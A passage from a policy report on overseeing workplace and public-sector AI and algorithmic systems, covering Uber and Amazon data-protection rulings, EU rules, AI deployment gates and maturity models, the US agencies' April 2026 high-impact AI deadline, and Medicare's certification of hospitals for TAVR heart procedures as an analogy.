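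On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case concerning drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The drivers lost significant income and asked for the personal data behind the deactivations. WageIndicator also reports a related case in which drivers from the United Kingdom sought information about how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated their average ratings.

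Uber argued that people had reviewed its fraud decisions. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found the reviews to be little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court. A software decision therefore doesn't become a human one just because a person confirms it. The court also held that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain its decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

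The drivers did not get their explanation immediately after winning. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. At that rate, another year of refusal would have cost about €1.5 million, which Uber could easily afford. The payment related to the cases of two drivers, one in the United Kingdom and one in Portugal (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Netherlands*, 2023).

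The drivers could thus use a court in the company's home base to make up for limited power in their own countries. But they had asked for information, and the order to provide it did not require Uber to redesign its system for everyone else. It is unclear whether Uber changed its practice in other countries. The drivers' lost income is evidence of harm, though failing to explain a fraud accusation doesn't prove it was false.

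### Amazon's warehouses in France

In France, the data protection authority (CNIL) challenged Amazon's warehouse software on workers' behalf. Warehouse employees carry scanners that record each item they handle, and Amazon used the data to calculate indicators of quality, productivity and inactivity. After press reports and employee complaints, the CNIL investigated and fined the company €32 million in December 2023. The CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) argues that the system kept several thousand workers under continuous pressure and might force them to justify even short pauses.

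Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which reversed much of the decision two years later. The table compares the two rulings.

| Amazon's practice | CNIL, December 2023 | Conseil d'État, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging items scanned less than 1.25 seconds apart | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Flagging scanners left idle for ten minutes or more | Unlawful | Lawful |
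| Flagging certain shorter pauses | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Keeping all the detailed indicators for 31 days | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The court found that the three indicators did not intrude excessively on workers' privacy or on their right to healthy and safe working conditions, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026). The court cut the fine to €15 million. The CNIL and the court disagreed about short pauses partly because they understood the indicator differently. The CNIL described it as tracking any interruption of one to ten minutes, while the court treated it as covering only the time around scheduled breaks, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*. A worker without access to the system could hardly have established which description was correct.

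The case took just over six years from the inspections in November 2019 to the final ruling, so workers on short contracts probably left long before it ended. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint board of Europe's data protection authorities, classed it as a national case in *Employee monitoring* (2024), so the decision did not oblige Amazon to change practices at its warehouses in other countries. It is unclear whether Amazon did so voluntarily. The upheld violation, that Amazon kept more data than it could justify, shows that a safeguard was missing, but neither ruling measured injuries or stress.

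### The European Union's new rules

Newer EU laws should make these rights more equal, but they are taking effect at different times. The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, about 43 million in the EU (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). It gives them the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*).

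All but four member states missed the December 2, 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries listed with Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. For now, a driver in Italy may have a clearer right to human review than a driver in France who uses the same app. The French driver can still rely on the GDPR, but the Uber case shows how slow that can be.

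The directive does not cover ordinary employees of firms such as IBM, for whom the EU's AI Act matters more. The Act classifies AI used to hire, evaluate or dismiss workers as high-risk, so its human oversight requirement applies. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using such AI. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2, 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety purposes.

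### The employers' case against local vetoes

Local rights to block software can delay a useful tool everywhere. Suppose a firm needs the agreement of worker representatives in 20 countries, and each group has a 90% chance of agreeing within six months. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 20 will have agreed by then is only about 12%. The firm could launch country by country, but it might then have to maintain several versions. A central team would have to test each version, and a fault corrected in one might remain in another. This could weaken the shared oversight that small units depend on.

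Limits on data can also hide problems. If one agent in a group of five gives customers wrong information in 20% of calls and the other four each do so in 2%, the group's average is 5.6%. Under a rule like Deutsche Telekom's, a manager might see only that average, and would know that the group needed help but not which agent to train.

Negotiation has these costs, but it can also prevent delay. Doellgast and colleagues report that the agreements at Deutsche Telekom and IBM made works councils less likely to oppose expensive systems the company wanted to use. Britain's Royal Mail and its union agreed in 2020 to consult while a new tool is being designed, limit trials to 90 days and set the criteria for success in advance. Workers therefore have influence before the company has spent much money, and managers have a date by which to expect an answer.

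Employers have also objected to international rules. At the ILO's June 2025 conference, the employers' group, the United States and China argued that regulating algorithmic systems was "mission creep" beyond the agency's mandate, according to Tech Policy Press' *The ILO debate on algorithmic management will define worker rights*. Yet common rules would reduce the fragmentation that makes local vetoes expensive. An employer that rejects both common rules and local vetoes has to explain how workers in units where they have less power should contest a mistake.

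### Better decisions or only better procedure?

Most of these victories changed procedure, giving workers explanations, consultation or limits on data. Nobody appears to have compared how often the software was wrong before and after those changes.

The evidence on safety is suggestive. Works councilors at Deutsche Telekom and IBM felt that their agreements had improved workplace health and safety, but they had a stake in that conclusion because works councils had negotiated the agreements. A US report by Equitable Growth (2024) found that monitoring used to discipline workers was much more strongly linked to poor health and well-being than monitoring used to support them. Restricting disciplinary use may therefore protect workers' health, but the link could also arise because badly run workplaces both discipline people more and make them ill in other ways.

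Other cases show more directly that workers can get software corrected by contesting what it does. The Las Vegas housekeepers got an employer to change an app that had sent them on inefficient routes. In Britain, a union agreement required the delivery company Hermes to reprogram its payment system so that couriers received at least the minimum wage and got their bonuses without having to claim them. Both changes could help every worker who used the system, including those who never complained.

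A successful challenge can also make a system less accurate. The indicator that flagged very fast scans in Amazon's French warehouses was meant to catch items that workers had put away wrongly. If Amazon had switched it off after the 2023 fine, the warehouses would have gone two years without this error check before the court ruled the indicator lawful.

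## Deployment gates for AI: what they measure and what they would change

In most of the disputes over management software, workers challenged a system their employer was already using. A deployment gate applies earlier, because a unit must show that it can oversee a system before using it. To set one up, a head office must decide what to withhold, what conditions to set, what evidence to accept, who may refuse and when to check again.

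### How a gate works

The head office first chooses what to withhold from a site, then sets the conditions for releasing it. A hospital group could let every site run a sepsis model silently and withhold only the alerts, since a score can't mislead clinicians who don't see it. It could then require that the hospital has tested the model on its own patients, that a named person reviews the model's errors every month, and that a doctor can switch off the alerts the same day. These conditions are more usable than "adequate oversight", which is too vague to justify a refusal.

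The unit then has to produce evidence. Documents can show that a reviewer exists, but not how many errors the reviewer would catch. To measure that, testers can plant known errors among the outputs, as EduPanel did with ratings of teaching videos, and count how many the staff correct. This method suits small units because they don't have to wait for enough real errors, but it still takes a fair number of planted ones. If staff correct 12 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If they correct 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

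Someone also needs the power to refuse deployment. A unit that assesses itself has a reason to pass, and a central team whose success depends on a fast rollout has a reason to accept that assessment.

Finally, the organization has to repeat the test after system updates, which can alter the system's errors, and after staff losses, which can reduce a unit's ability to catch them. Suppose unit B from the opening example passes with a catch rate of 60% and then loses a third of its reviewers. If the rate falls in proportion, to 40%, B's uncaught errors rise from 80 to 120 a month while it remains approved. Will reports that the Agriculture Department official who called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" blamed a lack of resources and contract support after cutbacks.

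### A grade for the whole organization

A deployment gate could require a minimum level of governance maturity. In *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) reviewed published guidance on AI oversight in health care and found that most of it assumes the resources of a large academic center. They designed the five-level Healthcare AI Governance Readiness Assessment (HAIRA) for organizations with varying resources.

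| Level | Intended for | Evaluation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Small practices new to AI | Vendor's claims and a basic acceptance test | Response to users' reports |
| 2. Defined | Any organization with AI in use, as an ideal minimum | Structured tests | Regular performance reviews |
| 3. Established | Community and regional health systems | Independent validation, including checks for bias | Set measures with thresholds for action |
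| 4. Advanced | Major academic centers | Studies that follow new patients | Real-time monitoring with automatic alerts |
| 5. Leading | Top academic and research institutions | Studies across several centers | Prediction of problems before they occur |

A hospital grades itself in seven areas, from who makes decisions about AI to how staff monitor it after launch. Its overall level is the highest at which it meets the minimum in all seven, so the weakest area decides the result, as in Simons and Broniatowski's scoring of authority. For example, a hospital with a strong committee and thorough local validation but no live monitoring stays at level 2.

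HAIRA can also account for differences within an organization. Hussein and colleagues give the example of a radiology department at level 4 in a health system at level 2, and suggest reporting both grades. A head office could grade each of its hospitals the same way. That would address hospitals' unequal capacity to govern AI, which *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) counts among four critical gaps in the regulation of AI in US hospitals.

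It is less clear which level a gate should require. Hussein and colleagues call level 2 the ideal minimum for organizations with AI in use, but elsewhere they label level 3 "production deployment". The choice matters because level 3 calls for a data science team. Hussein and colleagues set level 3 as the target for community and regional health systems, but acknowledge that many of them have no data scientists. They also acknowledge that there is little evidence such frameworks improve outcomes, and recommend randomized trials.

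### Readiness for one system

An institution can be ready for AI in general and still lack something that a particular system needs. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, make this argument against general maturity grades. They propose assessing an institution's readiness for one system at a time, in five areas:

- approvals, staff training and fit with daily work;
- access to data that represent the people the system will assess;
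- qualified reviewers who can override the system and refer people for help;
- money to maintain the system after the pilot;
- a legal basis for using the data, and a way for people to contest results.

Legara and colleagues would have assessors decide, without calculating a total score, whether the institution is ready for internal validation, a limited pilot, broader use or none of these. Doubts about whether the institution may legally share data could stop a project, while a shortage of trained operators might only restrict the project to a pilot. The assessors would include technical and compliance staff, frontline users and an outside reviewer, and they would repeat the assessment before each expansion.

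The proposal grew out of two projects in a large national school system. One used photographs to estimate young children's body measurements, and the other looked for early signs of learning difficulties in recordings of children reading aloud. The photograph project had collected data and begun developing a model within two months, but arranging access to more schools took more than six months longer. Before the speech project could expand, reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, a formal way to refer children for help, and protection against stigmatizing labels.

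Neither project had moved beyond a limited pilot when Legara and colleagues wrote. The two cases show that missing approvals, data and staff can delay a promising tool. But no similar project went ahead without these, so the cases can't show that having them prevents harm.

The STORM trial offers some support for judging each system separately. The reviews required no data scientists, so a gate at HAIRA's level 3 could have barred small centers from work they were able to do. A large center might have passed that gate and still lacked addiction treatment to offer. A test designed for STORM would have measured reviewers' available time and the number of treatment places.

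However, a large organization can't easily assess everything this way. A group with 20 hospitals and 30 AI tools might need 600 separate assessments, but only 20 general grades. It could reasonably rely on general grades for low-risk tools and save the specific assessments for tools whose errors could seriously hurt someone.

### A simulation with assumed detection rates

How many organizations would pass a gate based on maturity levels? In *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026) simulated hospitals with 150, 400 and 800 beds that used AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They compared their own set of controls with no governance, a simple register of agents, and a basic version of a general US framework for managing AI risk.

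Their maturity scale has four levels and is separate from HAIRA. To reach level 2, a hospital had to meet seven requirements at once. For example, at least 80% of its agents needed a named owner, and it could have no more than 0.10 incidents per agent per month. With the full controls, the share of simulated runs that reached level 2 within six months was 18.5% for the small hospital, 19.5% for the medium one and 21.1% for the large one. No run under any of the alternatives reached level 2 in that time.

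These shares come from 1,000 simulated runs for each hospital. The standard seems strict, since a gate at level 2 would have barred about four in five simulated hospitals even with the full controls. Incidents seem to have been a major obstacle. In the medium hospital, each agent caused an average of 0.12 incidents a month, which was above the limit, although staff withdrew old agents' access in 3.1 days, within the 14-day limit.

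The simulation can't show that a gate prevents harm, because the advantage is built into its assumptions. Prakash and colleagues assumed that their controls, once fully working, would detect 78% to 92% of problems, compared with 25% to 50% for the general framework. If 100 problems arise, a detection rate of 85% leaves 15 undetected and a rate of 40% leaves 60. When a simulated hospital stopped improving its controls partway through, the incident rate was two-thirds higher.

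The definition of level 2 also includes a low incident rate, so hospitals at that level would have fewer incidents whether or not the grading did any good. The simulation never barred a hospital from using its agents, so it did not test a gate. It also left out differences between departments, which Prakash and colleagues acknowledge may exist in real health care organizations.

### Comparing remedies for the weakest unit

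Units A, B and C illustrate what a gate would change. Each receives 10,000 outputs a month, 200 of them seriously wrong. Together the units miss 260 errors a month, 160 of them in C, which catches only 20% of its errors. The table compares what a head office could do about C.

| Action (invented figures) | Uncaught AI errors in all units | Sound AI outputs C receives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 260 | 9,800 |
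| Bar C from using the AI | 100 | 0 |
| Limit C to lower-risk uses | 140 | 4,950 |
| Raise C's catch rate to 60% | 180 | 9,800 |
| Have central reviewers check C's outputs | 183 | 9,800 |
| Let C pass a gate on paper alone | 260 | 9,800 |

Barring C removes the most errors, but C loses about 61 sound outputs for each uncaught error it avoids. Barring C is worthwhile only if one such error does more harm than 61 sound outputs do good. That may well be true for a tool that reads cancer scans, but it is probably false for one that drafts routine emails. If the head office could instead train C to catch 60% of errors, barring C would avoid only 80 more errors than training would, and C would lose more than 120 sound outputs for each of those 80.

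These figures leave out the mistakes people make on their own. Without AI, C's staff would still have to do the work, and if 1.6% of their 10,000 cases contained a serious error that nobody caught, the total would be 160, the same as before.

Staff at a barred unit might also turn to tools the organization hasn't approved, as US troops did when they used commercial chatbots before the Pentagon gave them GenAI.mil. Suppose C's staff put half of their cases into a public chatbot that is wrong 4% of the time, and catch only 20% of the errors. They would miss 160 errors a month, which would cancel the benefit of the bar. The head office would also have no record of the outputs, so it would have little chance of finding the errors later. No published study appears to measure how often this happens when an organization bars some units and not others, but the risk is a good reason to give a barred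 unit a safe alternative and to check what its staff actually use.

Graded access could provide that alternative. The table assumes that C is allowed to use the AI for half of its work, and that this half contains only a quarter of the serious errors, or 50. C would miss 40 of them, bringing the total missed by all three units to 140. The benefit depends on whether the head office can tell in advance which uses are less risky.

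Graded access also partly answers another objection, that units need to use AI to learn how to oversee it. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the capacity to govern AI develops through use. The study followed an 18-month rollout at a large hospital in Hebei Province, China, which used AI to question patients before appointments, support discussions of cancer cases and monitor drug levels in patients. As problems arose, the hospital had to settle who was responsible for what. For example, it suspended one of the three services until it had clarified who could authorize updates.

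But this hospital had strong digital infrastructure, so it was not a weak unit, and Tian and colleagues themselves recommend settling authorization and accountability before clinical use. Most of them work at the hospital, and they did not measure whether patients did better. Their account supports letting a unit learn from a silent run or a few limited functions much more than it supports giving an unprepared unit the whole system.

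With shared oversight, C could keep all of its outputs. If central reviewers see 80% of the errors that C misses and catch 60% of those, they remove about 77, leaving 183 across the three units. But unless they can pick out the risky outputs, they would have to read about 8,000 a month to see 80% of the errors. At two minutes each, that would take about 267 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs. If they read a random tenth of the outputs, they would remove only about ten errors. Such a sample can help estimate C's error rate, but it does little to protect the people affected by individual errors.

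Raising C's own catch rate to 60% would remove slightly more errors than central review, but tripling the rate is a lot to expect. In the STORM trial, a threat of extra scrutiny did not even get centers to complete more reviews. C would probably need more staff or time, and the head office should remeasure the catch rate after the training to check whether it worked.

If C can pass the gate by writing a policy and naming a reviewer, all 260 errors remain, because its staff catch no more than before. This could be worse than having no gate if the head office then stops watching C.

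### The US government's April 2026 deadline

US agencies have their own deployment gate. They had until April 3, 2026, to put the federal safeguards for high-impact AI in place, obtain a waiver or stop using the AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also requires agencies to plan how they would discontinue a high-impact system that performs badly.

Nobody appears to have published a government-wide count of how many uses complied, received waivers or stopped. OMB's inventory for 2025 lists about 3,600 uses, 445 of them high-impact. Shortly after the deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table gives the numbers available for six of those agencies, taken from FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

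| Agency | Reported as compliant | Safeguards incomplete | Retired or returned to development | Reclassified as not high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Labor | 1 | 0 | Number not given | 0 |
| State | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| NASA | 0 | 1 | Number not given | 0 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Energy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 91 | 4 | At least 5 | 3 |

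NASA told the reporters that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed both the monitoring plan and the independent review as unfinished. The only waiver FedScoop described covered a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which the Energy Department did not class as high-impact.

The table covers fewer than a quarter of the 445 uses. Many of the others were not yet in operation and so did not have to comply. Veterans Affairs, for example, had 215 high-impact uses but only 90 in operation after the deadline. The missing updates from the Justice and Homeland Security departments are a more serious gap. The two departments had 169 high-impact uses between them, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, and neither had posted an update when the reporters checked.

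Some of those uses could have serious consequences. FedScoop reported that Homeland Security was already using Mobile Fortify, a face-matching app for immigration enforcement, in January, although the app's impact assessment was unfinished. It also reported that the department did not publish its updated inventory until July. At Justice, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment before the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ says AI use cases grew nearly 31% in 2025*.

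Gaps in the agencies' paperwork make it hard to judge how much protection the rule provided. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards. AI Analytics found an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 uses, while about 71% of entries gave no information about appeals. These figures seem to predate the April updates. A blank entry doesn't prove that a safeguard was missing, but an official deciding whether a use may continue can't treat it as evidence that the use is safe.

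A completed entry can also be misleading. Veterans Affairs filled in every safeguard field for its 90 uses in operation, but the gate did not apply to its clinicians' chatbots, because the department had not classed them as high-impact.

#### Ways around the gate

An agency can avoid the requirements by deciding that a use isn't high-impact. In the 2025 inventory, agencies listed 110 uses that the rules presumed to be high-impact but that the agencies decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings identified 32 uses that agencies had classed as riskier in 2024 and downgraded in 2025, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

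Some of these decisions may be right. The Energy Department's two reclassified uses were general Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which may well have been low-risk. But "principal basis" is hard to apply when AI informs a person who makes the final decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision. That test would cover more uses and create more work for agencies. The government has instead been narrowing the class. In August, its personnel agency advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026).

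Waivers are another way to bypass a gate. A Homeland Security directive that took effect in September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses of AI. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule", according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). He pointed out that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date.

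The objection is strongest for the department's own bans, such as its ban on improper large-scale surveillance. Any waiver must still be consistent with government-wide policy, and agencies must publish waivers of the federal safeguards and report them to OMB, according to a law firm's summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. An emergency may justify a waiver, but an expiry date and a second signature from outside the AI office would make it harder for an exception to become normal practice.

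Like the conditions planned at HHS, the deadline applied to each use of AI rather than to each unit using it, so an agency could comply fully and still have units that lacked the staff to oversee it. For example, Veterans Affairs could complete one entry for AI that helps review colonoscopies without checking whether each medical center had anyone to monitor the results.

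## Certifying hospitals for risky treatments: two tests of gating by site

The federal deadline for high-impact AI is too recent to show whether a deployment gate prevents harm, but medicine has a longer record. Since 2012 Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for older people, has paid for one risky heart procedure only at hospitals that meet its conditions, and it has required those hospitals to report patient outcomes. The two tests of such a gate are that it should make patients safer and should not leave too many of them without treatment.

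The procedure, transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR), treats aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve between the heart's main pumping chamber and the rest of the body. Doctors insert a new valve through a thin tube instead of opening the chest. More than 3% of Medicare patients aged 65 or older have the severe form of the disease, according to Money Talks News' *Medicare Just Reversed a 14-Year Rule That Made Heart Patients Wait* (2026). In one large study that Medicare cites, roughly 45% of patients with untreated severe disease died within four years. A rule that keeps patients from having TAVR can therefore cause deaths, as can an unskilled hospital.

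### What a hospital needs

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, revised its conditions in June 2019. The table lists the main hospital requirements from CMS's *National Coverage Determination (NCD)* (2019).

| Requirement | To start a TAVR program | To continue one |
|---|---|---|
| Aortic valve work | 20 procedures in the previous two years | 50 valve replacements a year, at least 20 of them TAVR |
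| Open-heart surgery | 50 operations in the previous year | No separate minimum |
| Procedures to open blocked heart arteries by catheter | 300 a year | 300 a year |
| Physicians | Two with cardiac surgery privileges and one interventional cardiologist | The same |

An established hospital could also qualify with 100 valve replacements over two years, including 40 TAVRs, so one slow year need not disqualify it.

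CMS also set conditions for the surgeons and cardiologists. A surgeon new to TAVR needed at least 100 career open-heart operations, 25 of them on the aortic valve. A cardiologist new to TAVR needed 100 career structural heart procedures, or 30 a year on the left side of the heart, plus the manufacturer's training on the specific device. The two had to examine each patient separately and in person, record their reasoning for the rest of the team, and then take part in the procedure together.

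Finally, the hospital had to join an audited national registry that enrolled TAVR patients consecutively, so hospitals could not leave out their worst cases. The registry followed each patient for at least a year and recorded eight outcomes, including death, stroke, kidney injury and quality of life. A hospital had to meet every condition, much as some AI maturity scales grade a hospital by its weakest area.

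### Fewer deaths at busier hospitals

A 2019 study, summarized in the review *Volume-Outcome Relationship in Surgical and Cardiac Transcatheter Interventions*, used this registry to compare hospitals by the number of TAVRs they did. It covered 113,662 procedures by 2,960 operators at 555 hospitals from 2015 to 2017. The median hospital did 54 a year, and only seven did more than 250.

After adjustment for differences between patients, 3.19% of patients at low-volume hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 2.66% at high-volume ones, a difference of about five deaths per 1,000 patients. The study estimated that mortality was 19% lower at high-volume hospitals (95% interval 9% to 30%), though the two rates imply 17%. Mortality was also 24% lower for operators who averaged 70 procedures a year than for those who averaged 11.

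The link between volume and mortality remained when the researchers left out each hospital's first year, so inexperience in a hospital's first months doesn't fully explain the gap.

Earlier research had suggested a much larger difference. *The Relation between Volume and Outcome of Transcatheter and Surgical Aortic Valve* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies of 115,596 TAVR patients treated between 2005 and 2016. The odds of dying in hospital or within 30 days were 57% lower at high-volume hospitals. If 3.19% of patients died at low-volume hospitals, that would mean 1.4% died at high-volume ones, or 18 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients instead of five. The registry figure is probably the better guide to recent US practice, because it covers later years in a single country and uses one set of definitions.

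CMS requires hospitals to do at least 20 TAVRs a year, but the low-volume hospitals in the registry study, where patients died more often, averaged 27. A typical hospital in that group could keep its program if it also did 23 surgical valve replacements a year. The requirement therefore excluded very small programs but let many of the hospitals with higher mortality continue.

### Why the link doesn't prove that the rule worked

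The registry study compared hospitals that already had TAVR programs under Medicare's 2012 conditions. It included no hospitals exempt from those conditions, so it can't show how many more patients would have died without the conditions.

The study also does not establish that doing more procedures makes a hospital safer. Practice surely helps somewhat, but doctors may send more patients to hospitals that already have good results. Busy hospitals may have better intensive care or more experienced nurses too. If so, a small hospital would not gain those advantages by raising its numbers to meet the minimum. Adjustment can correct only for patient differences that the registry recorded.

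Changes over time are no easier to interpret. *Influence of center surgical aortic valve volume on outcomes* reports that deaths in hospital after TAVR fell from 4.5% in 2012 to 1.0% in 2018. Medicare's original conditions were in force for almost all of that period and may have contributed to the fall. But valves, technique and the choice of patients may also have changed, and any of these changes could have reduced deaths at every hospital.

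The same study casts some doubt on using surgical experience as an entry requirement. It grouped hospitals by how many aortic valves they replaced surgically. In the early period, when surgical experience should have mattered most because TAVR was new, mortality was 3.0% at low-volume hospitals and 2.8% at high-volume ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Later the rates were 1.3% and 1.0%. After adjustment for TAVR volume and other factors, the odds of death in the later period were 17% lower at hospitals that did more surgical replacements, but this result was only just statistically significant. Mortality also declined gradually as volume rose, so there is no obvious reason to set the minimum at 20 procedures rather than 15 or 40.

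A better test would compare hospitals just above and just below the minimum, or follow the same hospitals before and after a change in the rule. CMS could also have introduced the conditions at randomly chosen hospitals first, as the VHA did with its wider order for opioid reviews.

### Why count procedures instead of deaths?

The registry records every death, but small hospitals treat too few patients to be judged reliably by their own death rates. A hospital that treats 20 patients a year and has a true death rate of 3% will have no deaths in 54% of years. If the true rate is twice as high, it will still have none in 29% of years. Some of the wide variation in mortality that the 2019 study found among low-volume hospitals must therefore be due to chance.

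Researchers would need about 16,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 3.19% and 2.66%. A hospital doing 27 procedures a year would take almost 600 years to treat that many. The gap was detectable in the registry only because it pooled data from hundreds of hospitals. A volume minimum is a crude substitute for a hospital's own results, but a small hospital's results are hardly informative.

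Counting procedures also gives hospitals a reason to do more of them. A hospital that has done 18 by late November needs two more to reach 20, and might treat someone who would be better off with surgery or medication. The separate examinations by a surgeon and a cardiologist partly protect against this, but both doctors work for a program that may close if it misses its target.

### Patients who lose access

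Medicare has heard for years that its conditions keep some patients from treatment. According to Citeline's *CMS Is Taking Another Look At Its TAVR Coverage Rules*, the review that led to the 2019 rules began after three California physicians argued that the limits needlessly excluded lower-volume hospitals. The new rules gave hospitals more flexibility, and the American Hospital Association's *Medicare updates national coverage policy for heart procedure* said more of them might be able to offer TAVR.

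The Society for Cardiovascular Angiography & Interventions (SCAI), which represents many of the doctors who do the procedure, joined three other groups in opposing the proposed reduction in minimums. They cited the link between low volume and mortality, RevCycleIntelligence reported. Once the rules were final, SCAI's president called them a "fair balance between access and quality" and mentioned patients in rural and underserved communities, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *SCAI Supports CMS Decision Memo on Procedural Requirements for TAVR*.

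These arguments and expectations come from people who perform the procedure or represent hospitals that sell it. They don't measure how many poor or rural patients went untreated because of the rule. To measure that, researchers would have to compare treatment rates between similar patients who live near an approved hospital and those who live far from one, and check whether the gap shrank when a new program opened nearby. Even without the rule, small rural hospitals might not offer TAVR, because it requires expensive staff and equipment.

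Rural hospitals, though, would find the minimum hard to meet. An area with 5,000 Medicare patients aged 65 or older would have about 150 with severe aortic stenosis. If one in ten of them had TAVR each year (an invented rate), the local hospital would do 15 procedures, too few to keep offering TAVR however skilled its doctors were.

A small loss of access could cancel the benefit of a stricter rule, as a rough calculation shows. A quarter of the 555 hospitals in the registry study did 36 procedures a year or fewer. If those 139 hospitals averaged 27 each, they treated about 3,750 patients a year. Sending them all to high-volume hospitals would prevent about 20 deaths a year, assuming they would do as well there as the registry's adjusted rates suggest. Suppose that going untreated raises a patient's risk of dying within four years by 20 percentage points, another invented figure. If just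 100 of the 3,750 patients, less than 3%, could not or would not travel, their additional deaths would cancel out the lives saved.

### The 2026 revision

CMS opened another review in December 2025, after Edwards Lifesciences, the largest maker of TAVR valves, asked it to cover patients who have severe stenosis but no symptoms. In June 2026 the agency proposed changes that went well beyond this request. The table compares the 2019 rules with the proposal as SCAI's *Proposed TAVR NCD Released* (2026) describes it.

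| | 2019 rules | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital volume | Minimum numbers of procedures | No minimum |
| Who operates | A surgeon and a cardiologist together | One operator, or two if the team thinks it necessary |
| Examination before the procedure | Both specialists, in person | The operator in person, with more flexibility for others |
| Facilities | Heart valve surgery, interventional cardiology and intensive care on site | Largely the same |
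| Results | Audited national registry | A process for reviewing outcomes and improving quality, with no specific reporting mandate |

The proposal would replace a gate based largely on counts and audited results with one based on facilities and internal processes. A written process is easier to produce and doesn't penalize small hospitals for having few cases. But an outsider can check a count of procedures against hospital records, and would find it harder to tell a serious quality review from a monthly meeting that leads to no changes.

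The Heart Valve Disease Policy Task Force (2026), a group of 30 clinicians and patient advocates, endorsed dropping the volume minimum, and doctors often asked for this in their comments on SCAI's member survey. But nearly 68% of the survey's respondents wanted to keep mandatory reporting to the registry, even though 76% thought the rules as a whole should change. In a joint letter, ACC, SCAI and STS (2026), the main US societies for cardiologists and heart surgeons, credited the existing rules with building oversight through national registries.

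Under its final decision in September, Medicare now covers patients without symptoms only if evidence collection continues for them, and it has ended the evidence requirement for patients with symptoms, according to Zenopa's *CMS Extends TAVR Medicare Coverage in Win for Edwards* (2026). The report does not specify whether Medicare adopted the proposed change to the volume minimum.

Ending the minimum would allow a before-and-after comparison, which has been missing so far. Researchers could check whether deaths rose at hospitals that fell below 20 procedures and whether more rural patients received treatment. But if those hospitals could also stop reporting to the registry, researchers would lose the data they need most. Medicare claims would still record deaths, but they may lack the clinical detail needed to distinguish a riskier hospital from one with sicker patients. CMS could avoid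 this by ending the minimum first and keeping reporting mandatory for several more years.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Medicare can refuse to pay a hospital without having to run it or find work for its staff, because most of the hospitals it pays belong to other organizations. A head office that bars one of its units from using AI has to deal with the consequences itself. But it can also send the unit more reviewers, whereas Medicare's rule doesn't provide any to small hospitals.

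TAVR also changes more visibly than software does. Medicare covers only complete valve systems that the FDA has approved, and a cardiologist new to the procedure needs training on the particular device. A new valve therefore arrives as a separate product with its own evidence. A supplier can update a chatbot without changing its name or appearance, so the error rate a hospital measured earlier may no longer hold. Even an announced new version can make experience misleading. When Epic rebuilt its sepsis model, for example, staff who had learned what a score of 10 meant would have had to relearn it.

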